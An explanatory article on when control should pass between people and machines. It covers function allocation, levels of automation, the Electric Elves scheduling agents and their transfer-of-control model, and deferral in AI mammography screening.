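# When and to whom control should pass between people and machines

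## The decision to transfer control and the terms it needs

Transfer of control means passing the power to make a decision or steer a system from one person or machine to another. A pilot who switches on the autopilot transfers control to a machine. A program that stops and asks its user what to do transfers control to a person. Engineers and psychologists have studied how to divide work between people and machines since about 1950, under the name function allocation. In the 1990s computer scientists took up the narrower problem of when a program that could make a decision itself should hand it to somebody else, and when the program should take it back. They call this problem adjustable autonomy.

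An everyday case shows most of the difficulty in deciding whether to transfer control. An assistant program manages its user's calendar, and she has a meeting with five colleagues at two o'clock. It is now ten to two, and the program has to tell the others whether she will attend. She has not answered its message, and her phone's location shows that she is in another building. The program can answer on her behalf, keep waiting, or ask everyone to start later. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) studied this decision in a research group whose members had such programs managing their meetings. Several of the terms needed to describe the decision come from their work.

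*Capability* is how good a decision the recipient, the person or machine that would get control, is likely to make in this situation, taking into account the harm errors would do. The user is nearly always more capable than the program of deciding whether to announce that she will attend a meeting, since she knows whether she means to go and the program has only a location and a record of past meetings. The definition includes harm because some errors are worse than others. If the program wrongly announces that she is coming, five people lose some time, but if it wrongly announces that she isn't, they may cancel the meeting.

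*Availability* is how likely the recipient is to respond, informed and ready, within a given time. The user in the example is highly capable but currently unavailable. Scerri and colleagues point out that an agent that hands over a decision by email often has no way to detect whether the person has read the email, so a user who is considering the decision looks the same as one who doesn't know there is a question.

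*Authorisation* is separate from both. It covers whether someone has given the recipient the right to make this decision, who gave it, and within what limits. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the present-day version of the assistant, a language model with access to its user's calendar and email. The user may be happy for it to move a routine appointment but furious if it cancels an important one. People tend to state the result they want from such a program far more explicitly than what it is allowed to do to get there.

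The remaining terms concern everyone else. *Wait cost* is the loss that builds up while a decision remains unmade. It is close to zero an hour before the meeting and rises steeply once five people are sitting in a room. *Miscoordination* is the loss when people or machines that depend on each other act on different expectations, as when three colleagues hear that the meeting is off and two do not. Waiting often causes it, but a quick wrong answer can too. The program's one way to gain time is a *coordination change*, an action that alters the shared plan. Postponing the meeting by fifteen minutes annoys everyone a little but gives the user that much longer to reply.

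### Fixed allocation and levels of automation

For decades the standard approach was to divide tasks between people and machines once, when designing the system. Its founding document is a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, which lists eleven statements about what people and machines do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list. According to it, people are better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (which includes computation),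 and doing many things at once. A designer who takes the list literally automates the tasks listed as machine strengths and leaves the rest to people.

Fitts and his co-authors were more careful about their list than many of their readers were. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines might be built to do. They also urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down, because a person cannot decide well in an emergency without having already understood the situation for a short time. They described this availability problem some decades before most of the systems that have it were built. By 1962 Fitts himself was calling the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

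de Winter and Dodou defend it all the same, as a theory of what gets automated: if a machine does a job better, people hand the job to the machine, and otherwise there is little point. They add that the more elaborate models meant to replace the list tend to cover one narrow application each, often with laboratory tests only. As a description of where automation spreads, this seems fair. It is no help to the program at ten to two. Judgement is on the human side of the list, and the human is not answering.

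*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, set out a more graduated scheme with ten levels. At the lowest level, the person does all the deciding. Going up, the computer offers options, then recommends one, then carries out its choice if the person approves, then carries it out unless the person stops it in time, then acts and reports afterwards. At the highest level, it decides whether to act at all and whether to tell anyone.

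Advice becomes control at the point on that ladder where the action goes ahead even if the person stays silent. Suppose an assistant writes to its user, "You look likely to miss the meeting. Shall I tell the others?" If she doesn't reply, the others aren't told, so the decision is still hers. Suppose instead it writes that it will tell the others at five to two unless she objects. If she doesn't reply this time, the others are told. The assistant now holds control, and she has kept an *override*, the power to take control back or reverse the decision without the holder's consent. Both messages contain the same information and propose the same action.

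In driving, Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, separate assistance into improving what the driver perceives, suggesting an action, and taking over a function. Only the last of these moves any control. A system can do a great deal of work and still only advise: a program that drafts a complete calendar entry and leaves the user to save it has decided nothing. Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished shared control, where person and computer work on the same task at the same time, from traded control, where one of them gives the task over to the other. A transfer of control is a trade. (Wang and colleagues attach the two names the other way round, which is worth knowing when reading the driving literature.)

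The ten levels remain the standard reference, and Mirsky and colleagues still call them canonical in 2026. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken them more seriously than he expected. One weakness is that they describe a whole system with a single number, when a program might gather information freely, rank the options with some supervision and have no right to act on any of them. A larger weakness here is that a level chosen at design time stays fixed while the situation changes.

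### Allocation that changes with the situation

The engineer William Rouse, quoted by de Winter and Dodou, argued for change by asking why a task should be allocated strictly to one performer when, in many situations, either the person or the computer could do it acceptably. In those situations, the sensible choice depends on who is free. Often, though, only one of them is fit for the job, and which one varies from minute to minute. *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an automated car whose sensors degrade. The car can steer before the fault but not after it, so a fixed assignment would be wrong at one of those times.

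The progress of machines is sometimes given as a third reason to change the allocation during operation, but it supports this only when combined with the other two. On its own, it is a reason to revise the list often. The 1951 report stated that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could name machine learning, chess, face recognition and lip-reading as areas where computers had become capable or had overtaken people, and machines have advanced a long way since.

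Flexibility has drawbacks, which arise mostly when control is transferred. Flemisch and colleagues describe two problems that occur when the parties have different ideas of who is in charge. Each may act as though the other has control, so that nobody has it, or both may act as though they have it and compete for it. The meeting program can cause a milder version of the first problem when it sends its question and leaves the matter to the user, while she assumes that the program handles such things. Two pilots guard against this confusion with a spoken exchange, in which one says "I take control" and the other confirms. Flemisch and colleagues recommend the same discipline for machines, so that the party giving up control lets go only after clear signs that the other has taken over.

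Control can pass in three directions, and each has different problems. When it passes from a machine to a person, as in the meeting case, the weak point is usually the person's availability. When it passes from a person to a machine, much depends on who starts the transfer. A user who tells the assistant to run her calendar for a week has chosen the transfer, whereas an automatic brake takes over without anyone choosing at that moment, because the driver is too slow. Designers have long disagreed over whether to permit this. A common principle in the field is that the human must have final authority over the automation. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, reply that whether this is correct depends on the context, and use probability theory to support letting the machine initiate some transfers. When control passes between machines, the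 recipient will often respond at once, and the difficulty is authorisation. As Mirsky and colleagues note, connecting several agents does not establish which of them is responsible for a subtask, or what should happen to the plan when one of them fails to deliver.

### Responsibility, authority and ability

A designer needs some idea of who is fit to hold a decision before asking when to hand it over. Flemisch and colleagues propose that responsibility should not exceed authority, and that authority should not exceed ability. Ability here includes skill and resources such as time and tools, so it covers capability and much of availability. Authority is what a person or machine may do, including whether it may change who has control or only propose a change. Responsibility is a duty that someone assigns beforehand and that others use afterwards to apportion blame.

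In a hiring case adapted from *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), applicants record video interviews, and an AI system scores them on facial expression, word choice and tone of voice. Nobody gets an explanation of the scores. A manager has the final say on whom to hire but merely approves what the system recommends. Her authority exceeds her ability, because she may reject any score but can't tell which ones she should reject. Bad recommendations still go through, and her approval wrongly suggests that somebody checked them.

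If the company instead makes a recruiter answerable for any discrimination in the shortlist but lets only head office change the pass mark, the recruiter's responsibility exceeds their authority. The recruiter can see that a shortlist is skewed but can't correct it and takes the blame for it, while the people who could change the pass mark have little reason to check the shortlist.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat responsibility as something only humans can have. If so, when a machine is given control, somebody among its designers, managers or operators must still be responsible. The ordering is also hard to follow in practice. Flemisch and colleagues knowingly broke it in their own automated car because liability rules at the time required them to. The driver could still overrule an emergency manoeuvre, even though the car had started it because the driver was too slow. And since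 the ordering only sets upper limits, it doesn't address unused ability, as when a colleague knows that the missing user is on a plane but has no right to answer for her.

### Four early rules for handing over

Scerri and colleagues collect four rules for when an agent should give a decision to its user, all from research in the late 1990s.

- Hand over when the expected utility of doing so is higher, meaning that the likely result, after weighing costs and benefits by their probability, beats that of deciding alone. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel proposed this in 1999. The early calculations covered one agent and one user, so the five colleagues in the meeting room did not figure in them.
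- Hand over when uncertainty is high, as Gunderson and Martin suggested the same year. The stakes play no part in this, and an agent equally unsure about a lunch order and a cancellation would interrupt its user for both.
- Hand over when an error would do serious harm, an approach found in work by Dorais and colleagues from 1998. What is missing is how likely the error is, along with the harm that waiting for a person may itself do.
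- Hand over when the agent cannot make the decision, as in a 1996 system by Ferguson, Allen and Miller. This leaves out every case in which the agent can decide but would decide badly.

Expected utility is the most general of the four, because uncertainty, harm and incapacity can all enter the calculation as probabilities and utilities. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* illustrates it with LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's calendar and email program. LookOut reads an incoming message and estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule something. If the probability is low, it does nothing. If the probability is in a middle range, it asks the user, and if it is high enough, it opens the calendar and fills in a draft appointment. The calculation also takes into account the bother to the user. If the user ignores a question, LookOut waits for a time that depends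 on the same probability, then withdraws.

When a user does not reply, an agent can reasonably withdraw if the worst outcome is that the user has to open the calendar by hand. If colleagues are waiting for a decision about a meeting, withdrawing leaves them waiting. Scerri and colleagues object that, in earlier methods generally, the agent chooses once between deciding and asking, and has no adequate plan for when the person it asks does not reply. Letting the agent decide when time runs out returns the decision to the party that was uncertain about making it. Scerri and colleagues instead proposed planning several transfers of control in advance and letting the agent postpone the meeting between them. They tried this out in Electric Elves, a system of scheduling agents.

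## Electric Elves: scheduling agents that decide when to ask

Between June and December 2000, ten people in a research group at the University of Southern California used software agents to handle much of their office routine. The project was called Electric Elves, and each person's agent was called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. A Friday tracked its user's location using a GPS receiver, posted it on a web page, ordered her lunch and notified the other Fridays when she was going to be late. It could reach her through a dialogue box on her workstation, a handheld computer or a mobile phone. The Fridays also chose speakers for research meetings by auction, each bidding according to whether its user was able and willing to present.

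Friday's most frequent and hardest decision was judging whether the user would make a meeting on time. The user could judge this better, but asking her all day would have defeated the purpose of having an agent, and she might be traveling when a question arrived.

### The first design and its four failures

The first version of Friday learned from its user when to ask, as Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000) describe in *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*. When a user seemed likely to be late for a meeting, Friday suggested a remedy, such as a five-minute delay or a cancellation. The user accepted it or chose another, and ticked a box to say whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations. From these answers, a standard learning program built two decision trees, which make predictions by working through a series of questions about a case. One tree used eleven attributes, including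 the meeting's location, the number of attendees and the user's whereabouts, to predict which remedy the user would choose. The other used twelve to predict whether the user would want Friday to ask first.

Five people tried this for two weeks, and the paper gives results for two of them. One user's agent stopped making mistakes after about ten meetings, and that user gave it full autonomy. The other agent kept making mistakes, apparently because its user chose a different remedy nearly every time, and that user gave it no autonomy. Each user granted about as much control as the agent's record deserved, but neither agent's decision tree predicted whether the user would reply.

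That omission soon caused a problem. When Friday had learned to leave a type of decision to its user, it asked her and then waited indefinitely for an answer, while her colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday would act on its own. Performance improved, and they began running the system around the clock. In their 2002 paper, Scerri and colleagues list some of what happened next.

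- Milind Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the director of his division, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- David Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. It had again generalised too far, and again the time limit had forced a choice.

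The timeout was at fault in the second and fourth cases. After five minutes of silence, the decision returned to Friday regardless of how serious a mistake would be, even though the wait had not improved its judgement. The almost 50 delays had a different cause. Friday applied its learned rule correctly each time, and any single delay would have caused little annoyance. Together they added up to about four hours because Friday was not designed to count earlier delays or consider later ones.

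Scerri and colleagues concede that the decision trees might in theory have learned all this with enough training data, but a research group of ten has too few meetings with division directors to provide it. So they worked out explicitly what Friday should have considered.

### A model of asking and waiting

Their model has four ingredients. The first is decision quality, Q, which measures capability as the average value of the decisions that the person or agent in control might make, weighted by their probability. The second is the distribution of response times, which measures availability by giving the probability that the recipient answers in the first minute, the second minute and so on. The third is the wait cost, W(t), the total loss to the team if nobody has decided by time t. It never falls, and it stops rising after some deadline because the harm is then complete. The fourth is the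 coordination change, which has a size (say, fifteen minutes) and a penalty.

A transfer-of-control strategy can be written as a sequence of letters, with H for the human user, A for the agent and D for a coordination change. A number in brackets gives a time limit. H(5)A means that the user has up to five minutes to decide, and the agent decides if she hasn't done so by then. The first design was plain H before the timeout was added and H(5)A afterwards. Under HDHA, the agent asks the user, postpones the meeting if she doesn't answer, gives her more time, and makes the decision itself if she still hasn't answered. Any sequence stops as soon as whoever has control decides.

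To compare strategies, one calculates the expected utility of each. If p(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, then

EU = ∫ p(t) [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

For every moment at which an answer might arrive, the integral takes the quality of that answer, subtracts the wait cost up to then, and weights the result by how likely an answer at that moment is. When a strategy has several steps, the integral breaks into pieces, each using the figures for whoever has control at the time. For asking the user and taking the decision back at time T, it becomes

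EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_user − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_agent − W(T)]

This assumes that the agent decides instantly once it has control, which is fair for announcing that somebody will be late.

### When the agent should take the decision back

We find the best T by differentiating that expression and setting the result to zero. The answer is easy to interpret when responses are memoryless, meaning that the user's chance of answering in the next minute stays the same however long she has been silent. Let r be her rate of answering, which is 1/5 per minute if she takes five minutes on average. Let G be the quality gap, or how much better her decision would be than the agent's.

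Suppose she has not answered by time T. Answers arrive at rate r, and an answer is worth G more than the agent's own decision, so waiting gains an average of r × G per minute. The agent should keep waiting while the wait cost rises by less than r × G per minute, and take control back once it rises by that much.

In an invented example, the gap G is 6 and the wait cost is 0.1t², where t is the number of minutes since the meeting should have started. The wait cost therefore rises at 0.2t per minute. If the user answers in 5 minutes on average, r × G is 1.2, and the agent should take the decision back after 6 minutes, when 0.2t reaches 1.2. If she answers in 60 minutes on average, r × G is only 0.1, and the agent should take the decision back after half a minute.

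The table shows each policy's value in this example, compared with the agent deciding for itself when the meeting is due to start.

| Policy | User answers in 5 minutes on average | User answers in 60 minutes on average |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides at once | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, take back after 5 minutes | 2.5 | −1.9 |
| Ask, take back at the best time | 2.5 (at 6 minutes) | 0.02 (at half a minute) |
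| Ask, wait without limit | 1.0 | −714 |

The five-minute timeout is almost ideal for a user at her desk. For a user who takes an hour to reply, it is worse than never asking. The best wait for her is only half a minute, in which she has less than one chance in a hundred of answering, so if the interruption bothers her at all, the agent should not ask.

The gap matters just as much. If the agent's likely mistake is to cancel an important meeting, G might be 60, and then the rule tells the agent to wait up to an hour for the user at her desk. She will nearly always have answered long before that. A timeout of five minutes takes the decision away from her with more than one chance in three that she has not yet replied, to give it to an agent whose mistakes are expensive. Pynadath's cancelled research meeting is the same error in real life. (Taking a decision back from somebody who has not used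 it is a mild form of override. Aircraft systems that take over from a pilot who is still flying need a stronger justification.)

Under this rule, if the wait cost rises by a constant amount per minute, the agent's best choice is always either to wait without limit or not to ask at all. The agent compares r × G with the cost per minute, and because both are fixed, whichever is larger at the start stays larger. With r × G at 1.2 and a cost of 1 per minute, waiting is as worthwhile after forty minutes without a reply as it was in the first minute, so the agent should keep waiting. With a cost of 1.5 per minute, it should never ask.

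People in real offices don't follow this simple rule, for two reasons. First, wait costs usually accelerate as people become annoyed and later appointments start to slip. Second, after forty minutes without a reply, it is much more likely that the user never saw the message, so her rate of answering is probably lower than the agent first assumed. Either reason can justify a timeout where the simple rule would never use one. The memoryless assumption leaves out the second, though Scerri and colleagues found it a reasonable approximation for users who move about.

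Their first lemma generalises this reasoning. Adding a final step in which the agent decides improves a strategy if, at some moment, the expected cost of leaving the decision with the user indefinitely exceeds the quality gap. The lemma determines whether the agent should take control back at some point, but not when. In the example with the user at her desk, the condition holds from the end of the first minute, because from then on taking over is better than waiting indefinitely. But the agent can also wait one more minute and check again, and this remains worth doing until minute six.

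### Postponing the meeting

An hour's wait is a poor use of five people, even if it is unlikely to last that long. Postponing the meeting lets them leave the room. In the model, a postponement of length d moves the wait-cost clock back by d, in return for a fixed price C. If the agent postpones at time s and somebody decides at a later time t, the utility is

Q(t) − W(s) + W(s − d) − W(t − d) − C

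The cost that the team has already suffered, W(s), stays on the bill. After that, costs build up at the rate they would have had d minutes earlier. (The paper's running text prints the two middle terms with the opposite signs, which would make a longer wait a benefit. This version follows its summary of the equations.)

Suppose the agent postpones the meeting by fifteen minutes at ten past two, with the same wait cost as before, and the user answers at twenty past. The wait cost for the first ten minutes is 10. The next ten minutes run from five minutes before the new start to five minutes after it, so they add only 2.5. Without the postponement the total would have been 40, so the agent has reduced it by 27.5. Whether the postponement was worthwhile depends on C.

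The second lemma states that a postponement is worth including when it reduces expected wait costs by more than its own cost. Its value depends on how quickly the user replies. Suppose that in the running example the agent postpones the meeting by fifteen minutes just as it is due to start, and that an undecided meeting costs nothing before its start time. For a user who answers in one minute on average, the extra time is worth about 0.2, since she was going to answer anyway. It is worth 3.3 for a user who averages five minutes, 1.3 for one who averages sixty minutes, and 0.06 for one who averages a day. Postponing therefore helps most when the user is neither very quick nor very slow to reply, and Scerri and colleagues plot the same pattern for wait costs that rise exponentially.

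Longer strategies are not always better. The third lemma shows that for any number of coordination changes, however large, some combination of wait costs, response times and decision qualities makes exactly that number the best. The best number is usually small. One postponement slows the growth of the wait cost, so a second reduces it by less. People also mind the third postponement of a meeting far more than the first, so later postponements should carry a larger penalty.

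Together, the lemmas mean that no strategy is best everywhere. Even in a team, simply handing over control and waiting is right in some situations. Scerri and colleagues concluded that a single fixed strategy, like the one the first design had learned, would work only where response times and penalties hardly vary. They vary a lot for meetings, so Friday needed to be able to change strategy when its user left her office.

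### From the formula to a working agent

Electric Elves used a Markov decision process, a standard way of planning under uncertainty. It describes a problem as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the state has to include everything relevant about the past.

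For a meeting, the state records who has control, whether the user has replied, where she is, the time left until the meeting, its original time and its status. Because time is divided very finely, each meeting has about 2,800 states. In any state, Friday can ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting by one of several lengths, cancel it, or announce that she will or won't attend. If Friday asks, the next state either includes an answer or doesn't, with probabilities taken from the response-time distribution. Postponing always leads to a state further from the meeting.

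The rewards translate the four ingredients into this form. Friday gains reward for getting an answer from its user and for the meeting taking place, with more if she attends. It loses reward for keeping attendees waiting and for moving the meeting from its original time, and the loss is larger for a bigger meeting or a longer delay. It also loses reward for contacting her, more for a message to her phone than for a dialogue box on her screen. The penalty for postponing the same meeting a fourth time is infinite, so Friday can never do it. A limit like this would have prevented the almost 50 delays without any of the mathematics.

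A procedure called value iteration then finds the best action in every state. It begins by valuing each state at its immediate reward. It then repeatedly recalculates each value as the reward for the best available action plus the average value of the states that might follow, until the values settle. The result is a policy, a list of what to do in each state. Under one such policy, Friday asks the user first and waits if she doesn't reply. If she is still away as the meeting approaches, Friday postpones it by fifteen minutes on its own, in effect following the strategy HD. If she had returned to her office in the meantime, Friday would have been in a different state, for which the policy also lists an action.

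This approach deals with the four failures by weighing the harm each action could do. Wrongly cancelling a meeting with a division director would do so much harm that Friday asks first. One long delay disrupts the group less than many short ones. When time runs short and Friday's own judgement is poor, it can postpone the meeting instead of having to guess, as the first design did.

### What users may forbid or require

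In daily use, some people wanted some control over Friday's choices, for instance to make sure that certain decisions always came to them. Few people can express such a wish as a change to a reward function, so Scerri and colleagues gave users a tool for stating constraints. A user could forbid a state, forbid an action in a state, or require Friday to reach a state or take an action.

Some users forbade their Fridays to move a meeting into lunchtime. Others specified states in which Friday could do nothing but ask them. In the paper's example, a user who knows she will always answer from her office could require Friday to ask her if she is there when a meeting is due. Another constraint stopped Friday from acting alone in the last five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the other attendees whether its user was coming.

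Friday must have no chance of reaching a forbidden state, which limits its earlier decisions. If noon is off limits, Friday can't postpone an 11:45 meeting by fifteen minutes. If constraints rule out every action in some state, that state becomes forbidden, and so does any action that might lead there. The planner works these effects backwards through all the states. When it compares policies, it gives first priority to avoiding what the user has forbidden and second priority to satisfying what she has required. It uses expected utility only to choose between policies that are equal on both.

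These constraints bring authorisation into the model, and they work differently from penalties. A heavy penalty for wrongly cancelling a meeting makes Friday less likely to cancel, but it can still do so if enough people have been waiting for long enough. If the user has forbidden Friday to cancel, it can't, however many colleagues are waiting. Scerri and colleagues present the constraints largely as a way for users to pass on what they know about their own reliability, but a user might also just want to keep the decision.

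They also prove that the method always respects the constraints, but the proof covers only the states in the model. If the GPS receiver places the user in the wrong building, Friday will apply the constraints for a situation she isn't in. The model also doesn't allow for colleagues refusing a delay. Postponing a meeting always succeeds, and the disruption to other people's schedules counts as a penalty. This is probably fine for a fifteen-minute delay among colleagues.

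Between them, the users supplied ten distinct constraints. Together, these excluded 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the version that the researchers tested and cut the average number of permitted actions in the remaining states from about 3.3 to 2.5. With less to plan for, planning became 28 per cent faster. A great many possible strategies still remained, and no single user had offered anything close to ten constraints. People will rule out some of an agent's choices, but almost nobody will specify a complete strategy.

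### What happened in the office

Over seven months the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings, with fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half of their meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, including regular meetings they missed because of travel. Friday usually made at least half of these changes on its own, and people made the rest. Email about late arrivals nearly disappeared. The system also ordered many lunches. The agents settled five of seven speaker auctions without help, and the human leader stepped in for the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

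None of the four original failures happened again, and the remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a user a few minutes sooner than necessary. Scerri and colleagues call this the most emphatic evidence for their approach, and the new design's record is certainly better than the first's. But they did not run the two designs side by side, and the new one differed from the old in several ways, including the flat ban on a fourth postponement. The users also included the people who built the system. Tambe, Pynadath and Scerri all had Fridays, and they were perhaps more forgiving than other users would have been, or at least quicker to understand what had gone wrong.

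Users also felt they had less privacy with their location permanently on a web page, and they worried about the credit card numbers that Friday used for lunch. Some began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting. The model estimates people's response times once and treats them as fixed, but these users were changing their habits because of the agent. *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why*, a retrospective by the developers (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), returns to privacy and office norms.

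The model's figures show how much there is to gain from planning several steps ahead. Scerri and colleagues calculated the expected utility of four strategies for a user who stays in one place, and compared these strategies with what Friday's policy did.

| Situation | Agent decides (A) | Ask and wait (H) | Ask, take back (HA) | Ask, postpone, decide (HDA) | Friday's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
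| Small meeting, active participant, in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Same, away from department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Same, at meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large meeting, passive participant, in office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Same, away from department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
| Same, at meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

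The large negative numbers result from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, and their size is not meaningful. Comparing the first and third columns is more useful. When the user is in her office before a small meeting, asking her and then taking the decision back is worth nearly three times as much as deciding alone. When she is away from the department and her presence at a large meeting matters little, it is worth no more than deciding alone. Both results fit common sense, which is reassuring because the model has so many adjustable parts.

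Postponing does less well in the table, adding 0.15 in the best of the six situations and losing value in the other five. Yet Friday's policy began with two postponements in four of the six. The paper attributes this to Friday gaining time to reduce its uncertainty, which the simpler calculation leaves out. It reports a nearly exact match between model and agent if these opening postponements are ignored. This scoring is generous, since coordination changes such as postponements are half of what the theory added.

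To check whether only this office needed multi-step strategies, the researchers generated random groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers, with random response rates, decision qualities and penalties for postponement. Each group included one agent that could always decide at once but made worse decisions than anyone else. In 70 per cent of cases, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control. When waiting did almost no harm, the best plan was usually to give the decision to the most capable member and leave it there. When waiting did great harm, that member got a short chance to decide before the agent took over. Longer and more varied strategies appeared between these extremes. The 70 per cent figure depends on how the researchers chose their random numbers, so it is weak evidence of how often a real organisation would need such plans. The link between the harm of waiting and the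 best strategy is easier to believe, because it follows from the take-back rule.

The researchers also varied the cost of rescheduling and counted the states in which Friday's policy was to ask its user. Friday asked most when the cost was in the middle range, where the right answer was unclear. It seldom asked when the cost was low, because a mistaken postponement did little harm, or when the cost was high, because postponing was clearly wrong. Raising the cost of keeping colleagues waiting also made the number of these states rise and then fall, but this time it fell because waiting for a reply was too risky, even though Friday's own decision might be bad. Higher stakes therefore do not always lead to more questions. If an agent asks less as the stakes increase, a designer can't tell from the number of questions alone whether it is faulty or has calculated correctly.

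All these results depend on numbers that the researchers estimated. They put the average response time at five minutes for a message on the workstation, an hour on the handheld, and two days for the question of whether to give a presentation. They assumed that the user's decisions were anywhere from about as good as Friday's to ten times better. Near the settings they used, small changes made little difference to the policy, but elsewhere some changes altered it sharply, particularly changes in the value of a meeting that goes ahead without the user. The agent also treats any answer from the user as correct, whether it is careless or considered. If she says she'll be there in fifteen minutes, the model assumes she will, although she may be late.

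The harm from leaving a speaker auction open hardly varied from week to week, so according to the model, a single fixed strategy should be enough. The researchers replaced the Markov decision process for auctions with three lines of code that waited for the human leader and then decided. In a replay of three auctions from the logs, this code closed each auction within hours of when the Markov decision process had.

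They also tried the model on data from experiments by Goodrich and colleagues in 2001, in which human operators neglected remotely operated robots for varying lengths of time. The more a robot could do for itself, the less its performance suffered from neglect, and the model's curves had the same general shape. The test is loose, because they used the published results to set at least one of the parameters.

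### Later extensions

Friday's problem was easier than many because its decisions took no time to carry out. Telling five people that a meeting has moved is instantaneous, but sending a fire crew across a city takes time, and a person may answer after the crew has set off. Mirsky and colleagues cite 2009 work by Schurr, Marecki and Tambe as extending transfer-of-control strategies to urgent tasks and to actions that someone can interrupt partway. If stopping halfway does no harm, the agent can start on its best guess and break off when the person replies, so it no longer has to choose between waiting and acting.

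Another simplification was that each Friday had one user and considered one decision at a time. Scerri and colleagues recognised that a person who receives several decisions at once answers each more slowly. Under the take-back rule, if a queue of agents' questions makes the five-minute user ten times slower, the agent in the earlier example should wait only 36 seconds for her instead of six minutes, even though her judgement is as good as before.

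Teams with many vehicles and few people face this problem constantly. In *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) applied transfer-of-control strategies to many uncrewed aircraft under a handful of human supervisors, where no aircraft had an obvious person to ask. They represented each coordination task as a separate role so that the software could work out which tasks would benefit from a human decision. A small mobile program then carried the decision and its transfer-of-control strategy around the group, and either got an answer from a person or made the decision itself. This reserves people's attention for the decisions where it helps most, although the paper offers only initial results.

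Both extensions still assume that the agent has an accurate estimate of how good its own decisions are. In the Electric Elves the researchers supplied that figure, and an obvious improvement is for the agent to learn it. The first Friday attempted something close to this with its second decision tree, and its failures show why this is hard. The tree used a few ticks in a box to learn when users were content to be left out. A tick is evidence of the agent's competence only if the user ticked the box because the agent is reliable, but she may also tick it because the meeting is trivial or because she is tired of the dialogue box.

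Comparing the agent's proposed decision with the user's each time it asks would provide better evidence. But the comparisons end once the agent is confident enough to stop asking, and if its judgement then gets worse, the decline may take a while to detect. Asking occasionally in cases that seem settled would help, though some of these interruptions would seem pointless to the user. Medical systems that learn from data which patients to refer to a clinician have to estimate their limits in a similar way, with more at stake.

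For present-day agents built on language models, Mirsky and colleagues suggest using transfer-of-control strategies to govern when they act, ask for information, seek permission or return control. The models behind these strategies would need additions, because such agents use tools whose effects are uncertain and sometimes irreversible. Mirsky and colleagues also draw on the psychology of metacognition, which distinguishes how confident someone sounds from how well they can tell their right judgements from their wrong ones. An agent needs the second ability to know when to hand over control, but fluent language only makes it sound confident. Even an agent with that ability would know only what it is capable of. They add that an agent can predict how its behaviour will affect what people later delegate to it, but that gaining more autonomy this way is no substitute for keeping to the limits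 its user has set.

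## Medical AI that passes cases to clinicians

Most of Friday's difficulties came from uncertainty about whether its user would answer in time. A program that reads screening mammograms, the breast X-rays offered to women without symptoms, seldom has that problem. A radiologist will look at the scan today or tomorrow, and a day's delay does little harm. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the program or the radiologist can better judge that particular scan. Computer scientists call a model's choice to pass a case to a person *deferral*, and methods for training a model to make that choice *learning to defer*.

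Health services are interested in these systems because reading scans takes skilled staff so much time. In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. They read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, and there are too few radiologists for the work.

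### The deferral rule

Suppose the model has probability m of being right about a scan, the clinician has probability c, and asking the clinician costs k. The cost is in the same units as the probabilities, so a k of 0.05 means that the hospital would accept five extra errors in a hundred scans to avoid asking about all hundred. If the model decides, the expected value is m. If it asks, the expected value is c − k. The model should therefore pass the scan on when

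c − k > m

Suppose a model has a 0.92 chance of being right about a scan and the clinician has a 0.85 chance. If asking the clinician carries a penalty of 0.05, passing the scan on is worth 0.80, so the model should decide, as it should even with no penalty. On another scan, the clinician's chance is still 0.85 but the model's is only 0.70. With the same penalty, passing this scan on is still worth 0.80, so the clinician should decide. The model should keep this scan only if the penalty is more than 0.15.

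These probabilities are specific to each scan. A model that is worse than radiologists on average may still be better on half the scans, and the rule assigns those scans to the model.

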